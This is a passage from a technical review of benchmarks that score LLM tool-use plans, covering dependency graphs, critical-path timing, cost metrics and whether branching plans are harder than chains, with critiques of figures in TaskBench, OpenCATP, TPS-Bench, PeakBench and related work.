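- They may favour models trained in a similar way to themselves.
- Long explanations can raise a score even when the tool use is wrong.
- They rarely check whether input values are correct.
- They may fill gaps in the evidence from their own knowledge.
- Their scores don't show which predicted call corresponds to which reference call.

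Instead of using a judge, the benchmark has a program convert each call to standard text and match predicted calls one to one with reference calls that use the same tool. This avoids the problems with judges, and anyone can inspect the result. But a valid plan that uses a different tool can't match the reference, which is the problem judges are meant to solve.

The best scoring method depends on the task. Executing the plan works well for NESTFUL's arithmetic, and checking the final database works well for a shopping task. Neither method would catch the slow photo plan. A benchmark about chains and branching plans has to compare dependencies in some way, even if it also checks the outcome.

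### TaskBench's agreement with human rankings

Shen and colleagues checked their scores by comparing TaskBench's ranking of LLMs with a human ranking. They used two standard measures of agreement between rankings of n items:

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Kendall's τ compares the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order (C) with the number they put in opposite orders (D). Spearman's ρ uses the difference d between each model's two ranks. Both are 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Averaged over TaskBench's three tool sets, τ was 0.89 and ρ was 0.78. Agreement was highest for daily-life services (τ = 0.94, ρ = 0.93) and lowest for multimedia tools (τ = 0.83, ρ = 0.62).

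These numbers can't both be right under the formulas above. For two rankings without ties, a τ of 0.89 means that ρ must be at least 0.83, but the Hugging Face tools have a τ of 0.89 and a ρ of 0.78. The 0.89 is probably the percentage of pairs in the same order, written as a decimal, because the caption of the results table describes Kendall's τ as the proportion of aligned pairs. The other 11% of pairs would then be in opposite orders, and τ would be 0.89 − 0.11 = 0.78. That is compatible with the Spearman figure and still shows strong agreement.

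The result supports using TaskBench to rank models roughly by ability. It is weak evidence that TaskBench can separate two models of similar ability, because the models in its main results differ so widely. On the Hugging Face tools, edge F1 ranges from 7 for Llama-2-13b to 55 for GPT-4, and almost any sensible score would put GPT-4 first.

It also doesn't validate the scores of individual plans. A grader could penalise many correct plans and still rank the models well, as long as its mistakes affected every model about equally. To test the scores themselves, researchers would have to ask people to rate individual plans without seeing the reference, then compare those ratings with node F1, edge F1 and the other metrics. The three photo plans would be useful in such a test, because most people would surely prefer the plan with the harmless arrow to the one that sends a German sentence to an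 object detector.

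## How benchmarks measure the time and cost of a plan

If detection waits for translation in the photo plan, the user still gets the right results, but later than necessary. To measure this kind of fault, a benchmark needs data on how long each call takes and which calls depend on which.

### The critical path

The critical path is the slowest route through a plan's dependencies. Its calls have to run one after another, so their total duration is the shortest possible running time for the whole plan, however powerful the machine. A program can find it by calculating the earliest time f(v) at which each call v can finish:

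f(v) = d(v) + max { f(u) : (u, v) ∈ R }

d(v) is the duration of call v, and R is the set of dependencies. For a call with no dependencies, the maximum counts as zero. The largest f(v) in the plan is the length of the critical path.

Wu and colleagues give average durations for some of OpenCATP's tools, including 0.67 seconds for deblurring and 0.18 seconds for object detection. One of their examples also implies 0.29 seconds for captioning and 0.16 seconds for translation. With these figures, the photo plan works out as follows:

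| Call | Duration (s) | Earliest start (s) | Earliest finish (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| deblur | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 |
| caption | 0.29 | 0.67 | 0.96 |
| translate | 0.16 | 0.96 | 1.12 |
| detect objects | 0.18 | 0.67 | 0.85 |

The critical path goes from "deblur" through "caption" to "translate" and takes 1.12 seconds. Running the four calls one at a time takes 1.30 seconds, so concurrency can save at most 0.18 seconds, or 14%. The false dependency on translation puts all four calls on a single path, which eliminates this saving.

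Detection is not on the critical path, so a faster detector wouldn't shorten the plan. But if detection took half a second, the route through it would take 1.17 seconds and become the critical path, even though it has fewer calls than the other route.

### Time, price, turns and tokens

Benchmarks also count the price of the tools, the number of turns the model takes, and the number of tokens (short pieces of text) it reads and writes. These can change independently, as four ways of running the photo plan show:

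| Way of running the plan | Tool time (s) | Tool price | Turns with tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call per turn | 1.30 | same | 4 |
| "Caption" and "detect objects" in one turn | 1.12 | same | 3 |
| Whole plan in one turn, calls run one at a time | 1.30 | same | 1 |
| Whole plan in one turn, calls run concurrently | 1.12 | same | 1 |

Branching can save time and turns, but the price stays the same because all four versions make the same tool calls.

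The user of an agent also has to wait for the model itself. If the agent waits for all the calls in a turn before continuing, the total time is roughly

T = Σₖ (gₖ + wₖ)

where gₖ is the time the model needs to write turn k and wₖ is the time until the last call in that turn finishes. Suppose the model needs five seconds per turn. Moving detection into the same turn as captioning then saves 0.18 seconds of tool time and five seconds of model time. When tools are this fast, nearly all the benefit of parallel calls comes from having fewer turns. With a tool that takes a minute, the overlap would matter more.

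Fewer turns usually mean fewer tokens, since the model processes the history again on each turn. But a model that reasons at length before each call can use more tokens in three turns than another uses in ten.

### Price and Quality of Plan in OpenCATP

Wu and colleagues base their tool prices on AWS Lambda, a cloud service that charges for the time and memory a function uses. In simplified notation, the price of running tool t is

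C(t) = c₀ + τ(t) × Σₘ Mₘ(t) rₘ(t)

The fixed fee c₀ is $0.0000002, τ is the running time in milliseconds, M is the amount of each kind of memory in megabytes, and r is the rate for that memory. The sum covers ordinary memory and graphics-card memory, with separate terms for loading the tool and running the computation. Wu and colleagues found no standard cloud rate for graphics cards, so they used three times the ordinary rate.

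They add up the prices of all the tools in a plan, but for its running time they take the total of the slowest branch. Their main score, Quality of Plan (QoP), weighs the result against the price:

QoP = α P − (1 − α) C

P is the task score and C is the plan's price, both on a scale from 0 to 1. With the default α of 0.5, QoP ranges from −0.5 for a plan that scores 0 at the maximum price to 0.5 for a plan that scores 1 and costs nothing. The published results imply that C = 1 corresponds to a price of about $0.57, so an extra cent is worth spending only if it raises the task score by at least about 0.018.

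QoP has no separate term for running time. A slow tool costs more, but the price is the same whether or not two tools run at the same time. The correct photo plan and the version with the false dependency would therefore have the same QoP. This is a serious gap in a score for branching plans, and any benefit from concurrency appears only in OpenCATP's separate running times. Neither QoP nor those running times include the time or tokens that the planning model uses.

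The price formula also seems to count memory twice. Lambda's rates per millisecond are for a whole function and already rise with its memory, from $0.0000000021 at 128 MB to $0.0000000167 at 1,024 MB, but the formula then multiplies the rate by the number of megabytes. The published prices fit this reading. On sequential tasks, the plans from Wu and colleagues' method took 1.37 seconds and cost $0.09 on average. Without the extra multiplication, they would have cost less than $0.001 even at the highest rates in the paper's price list. Doubling a tool's memory therefore roughly quadruples its price per millisecond, so QoP penalises high-memory tools more than a real cloud bill would.

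### Where the saving in OpenCATP's example comes from

Wu and colleagues use the example of a request for a German caption and an object name for one image. They compare a chain produced by another method with a branching plan produced by their own. After a shared first step, one branch writes a caption and translates it, and the other names the object.

| Plan | Calculation | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|
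| Chain | 0.18 + 3.46 + 0.13 | 3.77 |
| Branching plan, run concurrently | max(0.18 + 0.29 + 0.16, 0.18 + 0.09) | 0.63 |
| Branching plan, run one call at a time | 0.18 + 0.29 + 0.16 + 0.09 | 0.72 |

The last row is not in the paper, and it assumes that the shared first step runs only once. Under that assumption, concurrency saves 0.09 seconds, about 3% of the 3.14-second difference between the two published times. The rest comes from using different tools.

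The 3.46-second step is almost certainly the one that enlarges the image. Wu and colleagues say their method leaves out enlargement because it costs a lot and would barely improve the result for this image. If the branching plan enlarged the image before the split, its critical path would take about 4.09 seconds, longer than the chain.

The two plans also do different jobs, since the chain never produces a caption. The example shows how much a planner can save by leaving out an expensive tool, but it shows very little about the effect of running calls at the same time. To show that effect, a benchmark has to run the same calls both sequentially and concurrently.

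### TPS-Bench

*TPS-Bench* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) measures whole agents, including the model's reasoning time. It has 200 tasks and 141 tools from 15 MCP servers, for uses such as web search, maps and calendars. Language models wrote small subtasks from the tool descriptions and combined them into larger tasks, which people inspected. Easy tasks have at most five loosely related subtasks, such as checking tomorrow's weather and recommending autumn recipes. Hard tasks have up to 50 subtasks, with strict dependencies between them.

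An agent first chooses up to ten tools, then works in turns, with instructions to run independent subtasks in parallel. The tasks are open-ended and have no stored answers, so Gemini 2.5 Flash judges the results. It splits each task into subtasks and marks which ones the agent completed. Its completion scores correlated with human scores at 0.84. Its subtask counts correlated with human counts at 0.76, so the judge and the human raters sometimes divided the same task differently.

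The results on hard tasks were as follows, with the last column calculated from the two before it:

| Model | Subtasks completed | Turns | Time (s) | Seconds per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 | 64.72% | 35.0 | 217.8 | 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 62.03% | 6.0 | 343.4 | 57 |
| Qwen3-32B | 56.72% | 3.1 | 226.2 | 73 |
| Kimi-K2 | 52.29% | 19.7 | 216.5 | 11 |
| GPT-4o | 45.08% | 2.5 | 76.8 | 31 |
| QwQ-32B | 29.36% | 1.05 | 171.0 | 163 |
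| Qwen3-1.7B | 26.75% | 2.4 | 42.0 | 18 |

GLM-4.5 mostly made its calls one after another and completed the most subtasks, while GPT-4o made many calls in parallel and finished in about a third of the time. Differences in the models' training, size or amount of reasoning before acting could explain the gap in success, so it doesn't show that parallel calls make agents less successful. The rest of the table doesn't fit that conclusion well either. DeepSeek-R1 came within three points of GLM-4.5 with a sixth of the turns, and Qwen3-32B did better than Kimi-K2 with far fewer turns. On the easy tasks, Kimi-K2 scored 74% in 3.7 turns, while GLM-4.5 scored 65% in 9.5.

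QwQ-32B scored low because it often issued calls together even when one needed another's output, and so finished almost every task in a single turn. In the photo task, this would mean asking for the translation before there was a caption to translate. A model that grouped only independent calls would avoid this mistake.

The times are also hard to compare between models. Xu and colleagues ran Qwen3-1.7B on their own machines and used online services for the rest, so the figures partly reflect the speed of each company's servers. QwQ-32B took more than twice as long as GPT-4o despite using fewer turns.

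The token counts also call for caution. GLM-4.5 reportedly used 12,600 input tokens per hard task, but the agent's instructions alone are more than 400 words long, so sending them in each of 35 turns would exceed that figure. The count must leave out some of the text that the model rereads, so it understates how many tokens agents with many turns process.

This also affects the benchmark's measure of value for money, the cost-of-pass:

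v = C / R

C is the average cost of the model's tokens for one attempt at a task, and R is the completion rate, measured as the share of subtasks completed. On hard tasks, GPT-4o cost 6.2 cents per attempt and had a cost-of-pass, v, of 13.8 cents, while GLM-4.5 cost 1.1 cents per attempt and had a cost-of-pass of 1.7 cents. Most of that gap comes from GPT-4o's higher price per token. Because R isn't the chance of completing a whole task, v isn't the expected cost of trying until the agent succeeds. An agent that fails the same subtask every time will never finish the task, however many attempts it makes.

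### PeakBench

A slow run in TPS-Bench can result from poor planning, slow tools or a slow server. In PeakBench, Chen and colleagues test planning and scheduling separately. They first ask a model to identify the dependencies between calls in each of the 300 workflows, and compare its answers with reference dependencies found by running the calls in different orders. They then give the model the correct dependencies and ask when each call should start. A simulator replays this schedule on small, medium and large machines, using measurements of each tool's running time, computing power and memory use. The simulated times don't include the time the model takes to produce the schedule.

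The overload score adds up how far, and for how long, a schedule exceeds the machine's capacity:

V = Σₖ Δₖ Σₘ max(0, uₖₘ − 1)

Δₖ is the length of a stretch of time in seconds, and uₖₘ is the demand for resource m as a fraction of what the machine has. For example, needing 120% of the memory for five seconds adds 1 to the score. The averages over the three machines were:

| Schedule | Completion time (s) | Overload |
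|---|---|---|
| Start every call as soon as it is ready | 8.62 | 5.87 |
| Run one call at a time | 15.19 | 2.93 |
| Best simple scheduling rule | 9.13 | 2.93 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro with resource measurements | 9.11 | 2.94 |

The first two rows show that starting calls early saves time but overloads the machine. Running one call at a time still causes some overload, which no schedule can avoid, because a few calls are too big for the smaller machines on their own. The best simple rule, which holds back calls that wouldn't fit, causes no more overload than running one call at a time and still achieves 92% of the time saving. The conflict between speed and safety is therefore much smaller than it appears from the first two rows. Careful scheduling matters more on the small machine, where starting every ready call gave an overload of 11.9, compared with 0.6 on the large one.

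The models did much worse than the simple rule when they had the correct dependencies but no resource measurements:

| Model | Edge F1 for dependencies | Completion time (s) | Overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.839 | 13.28 | 3.70 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.807 | 12.63 | 4.03 |
| GLM-5 | 0.772 | 11.81 | 4.62 |
| o3 | 0.771 | 12.98 | 4.31 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.764 | 13.20 | 4.36 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.733 | 12.62 | 3.46 |
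| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.688 | 11.16 | 4.43 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.663 | 13.13 | 4.59 |

All eight models added cautious delays, but without the measurements they had to guess which calls to keep apart. When Chen and colleagues supplied the measurements, every model's schedules became 2.0 to 4.3 seconds faster, and seven of the eight models caused less overload. In a further test with DeepSeek-V4-Flash, telling the model only how long each call takes left the share of schedules that stayed within capacity at 75%. Adding processor and memory figures raised it to 88%.

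Finding the right dependencies didn't predict safe scheduling. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had the lowest overload but came sixth of eight for dependencies. Within each model, Chen and colleagues found almost no correlation (between −0.05 and 0) between a workflow's edge F1 and its overload. This is not very surprising, because the scheduling test supplies the correct dependencies, so a model's earlier mistakes can't affect its schedule. The result shows that the two skills are largely separate, but an agent doing both jobs would still schedule badly if it got the dependencies wrong.

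### Comparing serial and parallel calls in the same model

Xu and colleagues tested the effect of parallel calls by running four models on TPS-Bench's hard tasks both with parallel calls and with one call at a time. Making one call at a time raised GLM-4.5's completion rate from 63.1% to 71.8%. It also slowed DeepSeek-R1 from 361.6 to 423.6 seconds per task and increased its token use from 11,600 to 12,600. Xu and colleagues suggest that the extra turns give a model more chances to identify dependencies before acting.

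This is better evidence for a trade-off than the comparison between models, but GLM-4.5 is a strange example. Xu and colleagues report that it already made its calls strictly in sequence, so the serial setting should have changed little. Some of the gain may come from random variation or the different instructions.

They also trained Qwen3-1.7B on 100 tasks, rewarding it for completing tasks and for making calls in parallel. Its completion rate on hard tasks rose from 26.75% to 33.13%, and its average time fell from 42.0 to 36.1 seconds. But the model also became much better at choosing tools and wrote less than half as many tokens, so parallel calls may explain only a small part of either improvement.

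Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026), in *Gaia2*, made a larger comparison. Their benchmark simulates a smartphone with 12 apps and 101 tools, and its clock keeps running while the model thinks. They normally allow one call per step, but they also tested three models with parallel calls, including GPT-5 at two levels of reasoning. These are the results for tasks that need a long series of changes, such as updating many contacts:

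| Model | Success, one call at a time | Success, parallel calls | Change in time (s) | Change in steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.8% | 7.5% | +71 | −1.0 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 57.9% | 59.7% | −68 | −10.7 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 31.9% | 34.9% | −64 | −14.0 |
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 52.7% | 51.7% | −435 | −13.0 |

The success rates in the serial column have standard errors of about two points, so the small changes for Claude and GPT-5 could easily be due to chance, though Llama's fall of 6.3 points probably isn't. Parallel calls seem to have saved the stronger models time with little or no reduction in their success rates, while the weakest model became slower and less successful.

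The two GPT-5 rows show why the number of steps is a poor substitute for time. Both versions saved 13 or 14 steps, but this cut the time by 64 seconds with minimal reasoning and 435 seconds with low reasoning, because the low-reasoning version spends longer on reasoning before each step.

On tasks with deadlines, parallel calls raised or lowered the success rate by at most 1.5 points. Thinking time had a far larger effect. GPT-5 with high reasoning completed none of these tasks under normal conditions, but completed 34.4% when Froger and colleagues did not count its thinking time.

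Yue and colleagues looked at whether parallel calls work better when an agent plans the dependencies first. Their agent, ParaAgent, searches for tools, writes a plan with its dependencies, and runs the calls in layers. They compared it with agents that make serial calls and agents that make parallel calls without a dependency plan. The table gives the percentage of ToolBench tasks solved within two attempts, averaged over three groups of tasks:

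| Model | Serial calls | Parallel calls, no dependency plan | Parallel calls with a dependency plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 30.9 | 29.3 | – |
| Qwen3-32B | 41.0 | 31.6 | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.0 | 55.5 | – |
| ParaAgent (trained from Qwen3-4B) | – | – | 59.9 |

ParaAgent solved about twice as many tasks as the other two agents based on Qwen3-4B. But it had been trained on tool use, including 10,906 example runs and reinforcement learning on 16,384 tasks, and the other two had none of this training. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of planning dependencies from that of training.

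Even the first two columns provide little evidence about parallel calls. Yue and colleagues report that ParaAgent averaged about two actions per turn, while no other agent averaged more than 1.1. The agents in the second column could make parallel calls but rarely did, so Qwen3-32B's drop of more than nine points must come mostly from something else, perhaps the different prompt.

A fairer test compares two trained versions of ParaAgent, one with the full set of rewards and one without the reward for declaring the right dependencies and making each call wait for its inputs. Without that reward, success on the first attempt fell from 49.7% to 44.6% on ToolBench, and from 24% to 18% on a second benchmark, API-Bank. The average number of turns also fell slightly, from 3.76 to 3.52. Yue and colleagues suggest that the version without the reward took fewer turns because it made calls before their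 inputs were ready, the same mistake that QwQ-32B made. The API-Bank difference is only three tasks out of 50, and repeated training runs might vary by a few points anyway, but success fell on both benchmarks, as one would expect.

Web research is an easier case for parallel calls because one search rarely depends on another in the same turn. In the W&D experiment described earlier, making three calls per turn instead of one roughly halved the number of turns, to 23.8, and the two-point gain in accuracy could easily be due to chance. But the agent made about 71 calls in total, over 50% more than the 45.7 it made one at a time. If a search service charges for every query, the faster agent therefore costs more in search fees.

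## Whether non-sequential tasks are harder for models

Benchmark builders often report that models do worse on branching plans than on chains. Wu and colleagues found a large drop in OpenCATP, and Qiao and colleagues concluded from WorFBench that LLMs are worse at planning graphs than sequences. But neither comparison isolates the effect of the plan's shape. TaskBench comes closer, and there is almost no difference on two of its three tool sets.

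To isolate the effect of shape, a benchmark has to keep the number of calls n and the tool set D the same. If S is a model's average score, the effect of branching is

Δ(n, D) = S(chain; n, D) − S(branching; n, D)

and branching tasks are harder if Δ is positive. The photo plan, for example, has four calls. A fair comparison would be a chain of four calls to similar tools, such as restoring a photo's colour, deblurring it, captioning it and translating the caption.

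It isn't obvious that Δ should be positive. The photo plan has a depth of three, compared with four for a chain of four calls. If captioning fails in the chain, no later call can work, but the photo plan still gives the user the object names. In the 2023 HuggingGPT test described earlier, GPT-4's plans agreed with experts' plans more often for branching requests than for sequential ones, although the sample was small.

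### The drop in OpenCATP

Wu and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo on OpenCATP's 87 sequential and 24 non-sequential tasks. With a few worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4 Turbo's task score was 0.665 on the sequential tasks and 0.482 on the non-sequential ones. Its Quality of Plan, which also takes the price of the tools into account, fell from 0.208 to 0.091, mostly because of the lower task score. Both models are old, so these results are now mainly of historical interest.

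Scores differ greatly between types of output, which the averages don't show. The table shows task scores for four ways of prompting GPT-4 and for CATP-LLM, a 7-billion-parameter model that Wu and colleagues fine-tuned for this kind of planning. The HYDRA method has the model write code to call the tools. The last column is half of each planner's average score on the sequential tasks.

| Planner | Sequential, image output | Sequential, text output | Non-sequential, text output | Non-sequential, image and text output | Half the sequential average |
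|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no examples | 0.699 | 0.616 | 0.654 | 0.315 | 0.329 |
| GPT-4, a few examples | 0.714 | 0.616 | 0.635 | 0.330 | 0.333 |
| GPT-4, HuggingGPT prompt | 0.675 | 0.616 | 0.624 | 0.326 | 0.323 |
| GPT-4, HYDRA | 0.597 | 0.623 | 0.326 | 0.347 | 0.305 |
| CATP-LLM | 0.711 | 0.651 | 0.641 | 0.528 | 0.341 |

Text is the only output type that appears in both the sequential and non-sequential tasks. On text-output tasks, few-shot GPT-4 did slightly better when the task was non-sequential. Its overall drop on non-sequential tasks comes from those that ask for both an image and a text, where it scored almost exactly half of its sequential average.

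A planner that delivered one of the two outputs every time would score half, because a missing output scores zero. In the earlier example, the task is to repair a grey, low-resolution photo and label what it shows. If a model classifies the enlarged photo instead of putting the enlarging tool and the classifier on separate branches, its plan is a chain that ends in a label. The program has produced the repaired photo along the way, but under the scoring rule for chains that photo would probably count as missing. The low scores may therefore partly reflect what the grader accepts as an output.

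GPT-3.5 often produced plans that could not run. On the non-sequential tasks, 42% of its plans were invalid with no examples, 67% with the HuggingGPT prompt, and 75% with a few examples. These percentages match 5/12, 8/12 and 9/12 when rounded, so they probably come from only 12 or 24 different plans, although the test has 480 samples. They are also hard to reconcile with the task scores. GPT-3.5 averaged 0.281 with a few examples, so if every invalid plan had scored zero, the valid quarter would have to average about 1.1, above the maximum of 1.

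Wu and colleagues attribute the invalid plans to the complexity of the non-sequential tasks, but they don't give the corresponding percentages for sequential tasks. Sequential tasks can also lead to invalid plans. When they removed a filter that stops CATP-LLM from choosing impossible next steps, 30% of its plans for sequential tasks became invalid.

### Writing a branching plan as a sequence

CATP-LLM had the smallest drop on non-sequential tasks among the planners with high sequential scores. Its task score fell from 0.681 to 0.585, and its Quality of Plan from 0.261 to 0.192. Wu and colleagues attribute its success with branching partly to a plan language they designed for it. An LLM writes one token after another, which suits a list of tools better than a branching graph. The plan language turns any DAG into a list by writing each tool's sources directly after the tool.

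Every tool has two tokens of its own, one for calling the tool and one for using its output. A further token stands for data that comes with the task, such as the user's photo. Four markers open and close the plan and each list of sources. Without the markers, the photo plan reads:

deblur (task), caption (deblur), translate (caption), detect objects (deblur)

The plan branches because "deblur" appears as a source twice. For a join, a tool has two sources in its list. The photo plan takes 18 tokens, with four for each tool and two for the start and end. A chain of four tools with one input each also takes 18, so branching doesn't make a plan longer.

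The model builds this list with two output layers. One chooses the next tool or ends the plan, and the other chooses the tool's sources or closes the list. The filter mentioned above removes invalid choices, such as a source that isn't in the plan yet. Since a tool can only use the output of earlier tools, the plan can't contain a loop.

The plan language alone doesn't explain CATP-LLM's results. Wu and colleagues trained the same base model, Llama2-7B, with two older methods and had it write plans in the same language. Its score fell from 0.634 to 0.346 with the method that imitates correct plans, and from 0.715 to 0.401 with the method that learns from the results of finished plans. CATP-LLM also receives feedback on unfinished plans and detailed information about the cost of each tool. The ablations remove parts of the training method but not the plan language, and they cover only the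 sequential tasks.

### What else differs between OpenCATP's two halves

The sequential tasks come from OpenAGI, while GPT-4 wrote the non-sequential ones to fit sampled plans. The two sets may therefore differ in wording and mix of tools for reasons unrelated to branching.

A missing step also lowers the score much less in the sequential half. Wu and colleagues score an image by how similar it is to the correct one, and a photo with one defect left may still be very similar. For image tasks, the HYDRA plans cost a third as much as those from GPT-4 with a few examples and took 0.6 seconds instead of 2.1, so they must have left out some of the expensive repairs. They still scored 0.597, compared with 0.714 for the GPT-4 plans. In the non-sequential half, a plan that leaves out one of two outputs loses half the marks.

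The two halves also use different prompts. GPT-4 only had to list the tools for sequential tasks, but for non-sequential ones it also had to write each tool's sources, in a nested list with strict punctuation. A model could understand both tasks equally well and still make more mistakes in the second format. Wu and colleagues introduced this format because models did poorly on non-sequential tasks without it, so it probably helped. A fair comparison would still use it for sequential tasks too.

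Finally, the non-sequential tasks may need more tools. For tasks with text output, GPT-4's plans cost an average of $0.133 when the task was sequential and $0.197 when it was non-sequential, so the non-sequential plans used more tools or more expensive ones.

### The shape of the plan in TaskBench

Shen and colleagues drew TaskBench's chains and DAGs from the same tool graphs, had GPT-4 write the requests for both in the same way, and gave the tested models the same prompt and answer format. This avoids most of the problems with OpenCATP, though the results are just as old. The table shows GPT-4's edge F1 (the score for predicted arrows) and the average difference for all ten models in the main results.

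| Tool set | GPT-4, chains | GPT-4, DAGs | Average change from chains to DAGs, ten models | Models that did worse on DAGs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 55.7 | 56.4 | +0.2 | 4 of 10 |
| Multimedia | 69.3 | 71.6 | −0.3 | 4 of 10 |
| Daily-life services | 83.5 | 42.0 | −27.7 | 10 of 10 |

On the first two tool sets, the shape of the plan made almost no difference on average. The differences for individual models don't follow a clear pattern either. Claude 2, for example, did 5 points better on DAGs with the Hugging Face tools but 5 points worse with the multimedia tools.

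The averages suggest that nearly all of TaskBench's DAGs branch or join, rather than being chains with an extra arrow. In each of the three sets, the average number of tools across all items is almost exactly one more than the average number of arrows. A chain of n tools has n − 1 arrows, so if the DAGs are connected, nearly all of them must have n − 1 arrows too. A connected plan with n − 1 arrows must contain a concurrent pair unless it is a chain. These DAGs are still simple, so they provide little evidence about plans with many joins.

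All ten models did worse on DAGs than on chains in the daily-life services, but this is only weak evidence that DAGs are harder. Any tool in that tool graph may follow any other, so many arrows in the reference plans don't represent anything the task requires. GPT-4 failed only at predicting the arrows. It still chose the right tools for DAGs (a node F1 of 96) and filled in their inputs almost as well as for chains (70 against 71).

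A model can predict arbitrary arrows in a chain by keeping the tools in the order the request mentions them. This doesn't work for a DAG. Suppose a request mentions ordering food, ordering a taxi and sending a message, and the sampler happened to draw arrows from the food order to both of the other calls. A model that answers with a chain gets one of the two arrows right, for an edge F1 of 0.5. The result is the same for a three-tool plan with a join, where two tools both point to the third. For GPT-4, Claude 2, Gemini Pro and GPT-3.5, scores on daily-life DAGs were 44% to 51% of their scores on chains, which is roughly what this strategy would produce.

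The daily-life numbers also aren't very consistent. GPT-4's edge F1 for this set is 80.5 overall, 83.5 for chains and 42.0 for DAGs. These scores are only possible together if DAGs contributed about 7% of the arrows or less, but more than half of the generated daily-life items with several tools were DAGs. In a separate test of how examples in the prompt affect performance, apparently on the same tools, GPT-4's edge F1 was 35 with no examples and 52 with two. GPT-4 also scored 20 points below the older text-davinci-003 in the two-example test, although it led by 26 points in the main results. The drop on daily-life DAGs is too large to be random variation, but these inconsistencies make its exact size unreliable.

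### The number of tools

The number of tools in a plan has a much clearer effect on accuracy than the plan's shape. Shen and colleagues report how often GPT-4's plan matched the reference exactly, apparently for the multimedia tools. The last column below gives 0.85ⁿ, the probability that GPT-4 would get a plan of n tools right if it had an independent 85% chance of getting each tool and its arrows right.

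| Tools in the plan | Items | Exact match | 0.85ⁿ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,059 | 96% | 85% |
| 2 | 278 | 85% | 72% |
| 3 | 1,313 | 60% | 61% |
| 4 | 1,280 | 54% | 52% |
| 5 | 731 | 42% | 44% |
| 6 | 290 | 39% | 38% |
| 7 | 151 | 36% | 32% |
| 8 | 60 | 25% | 27% |
| 9 | 55 | 22% | 23% |
| 10 | 64 | 31% | 20% |

This simple model fits well from three tools to nine. Larger plans are harder to get completely right mainly because GPT-4 has more chances to make a mistake, and each tool seems about as difficult in a large plan as in a small one. The result for ten tools is higher than expected, but with 64 items the gap could be partly due to chance.

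GPT-4 did better than the formula predicts on plans with one or two tools, but its performance dropped sharply between two tools and three. Branching probably did not cause the drop, even though three is the smallest number of tools with which a connected plan can branch. If it had, GPT-4's edge F1 should have been lower on multimedia DAGs than on chains, but it was slightly higher.

The effect of plan size is large enough to be mistaken for an effect of shape. If a benchmark's chains used three tools and its branching plans used five, GPT-4's exact-match score would be 19 points lower on the branching plans even if shape made no difference. Size affects newer models too. In the tests with invented functions described earlier, GPT-5 did far worse when a task needed more functions.

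TaskBench reports results by plan size and by plan shape but not by both together, though its raw data would allow it. Chains and DAGs may differ in average size, since two-tool plans can only be chains. If the DAGs are larger, the equal scores for chains and DAGs on the first two tool sets would mean that branching made the arrows slightly easier to predict in plans of the same size.

### Ordering the steps and drawing the graph

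In WorFBench, Qiao and colleagues gave each answer one score for the order of its steps and another for its graph. GPT-4 averaged 67.3 for order and 52.5 for the graph, a gap of about 15 points. Both scores come from the same tasks, so the gap doesn't measure whether non-sequential tasks are harder than sequential ones.

The graph score is also stricter, even if the task is a chain. Suppose the reference is A → B → C → D and a model leaves out B, answering A → C → D. All three of its steps are in a valid order, so the order score is

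2 × 3 / (3 + 4) = 0.86

For the graph, the scoring program looks for the largest set of steps with the same arrows in both plans. The model's arrow from A to C isn't in the reference, so the largest set has only two steps, such as C and D. The graph score is

2 × 2 / (3 + 4) = 0.57

Leaving out one step of a chain therefore creates a 29-point gap without branching. This would explain why the gap is so similar for all the models, ranging from 14 to 20 points. Llama-2-13B, which scored only 47.1 for order, has almost the same gap as GPT-4.

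A second experiment is more informative. Qiao and colleagues gave the models the correct list of steps and asked them only to draw the arrows. GPT-4's average graph score rose from 52.5 to 74.6, so nearly half of the marks it had been losing came from finding and describing the steps. The rest came from the arrows:

| Type of task | GPT-4's graph score | With the correct steps given |
|---|---|---|
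| Function calls | 62.1 | 77.0 |
| Reasoning problems | 55.2 | 84.2 |
| Simulated environments | 56.2 | 77.9 |
| Everyday how-to questions | 36.4 | 59.4 |

GPT-4 was worst at drawing the arrows between steps for how-to questions, such as how to pack a bag for a long flight. People can do many of these steps in several orders, so it is often unclear which arrows the reference answer should contain. GPT-4 did much better on reasoning problems, where one step usually needs the result of another.

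GPT-4 also generated the arrows in the reference graphs, from the same lists of steps. The score of 74.6 therefore partly measures how consistently GPT-4 produces the same arrows, although the tested version may be different and people had checked the references. If GPT-4 can't reliably reproduce those arrows, some of the remaining errors probably occur where more than one graph is reasonable. Others are real mistakes, like o1's plan that made two unrelated jobs wait for a third.

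Training narrowed the gap, mostly on familiar kinds of task. After fine-tuning on WorFBench's 18,679 training examples, Qwen-2-7B's gap fell from 16.7 to 9.0 points on tasks like those in its training data, from 17.9 to 13.7 on unseen tool-calling tasks, and only from 14.5 to 13.7 on unseen database tasks.

### Parallel plans and newer models

*TRAJECT-Bench* (2025) has separate sets of sequential and parallel queries within each domain, which is closer to the comparison needed to test whether non-sequential tasks are harder. A parallel item has a list of tools, while a sequential item has an ordered list that records which value each tool passes to the next. In one chain of four calls, the first lists a radio service's countries, the second uses the chosen country's id to find its channels, the third searches Spotify with a genre, and the fourth uses the resulting artist id to retrieve the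 artist's profile. Each link in this chain is a value that the next tool requires, unlike many of the arrows in TaskBench's daily-life plans.

The parallel queries come in a simple and a hard version, so any gap between parallel and sequential tasks depends on which version one uses. A fair comparison would also need the same number of tools in both kinds of task. The parallel queries seem to consist of independent calls, so a model that handles them well might still have trouble with the photo plan, where it has to work out which calls are independent and which have to wait.

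Guan, Yin and Shen (2026), in *ParaRecover*, tested newer models on a different problem, recovering from errors in a branching plan. In each of the benchmark's 10,626 cases, a model receives a partly completed plan and the latest tool results, then has to explain any errors and write a corrected plan. The errors include wrong dependencies, incorrect inputs, timeouts and unnecessary calls. Some occurred in real runs, and Guan and colleagues inserted others into correct runs. In the easier cases the error is in the latest round, while in the harder ones errors have spread or accumulated over several rounds.

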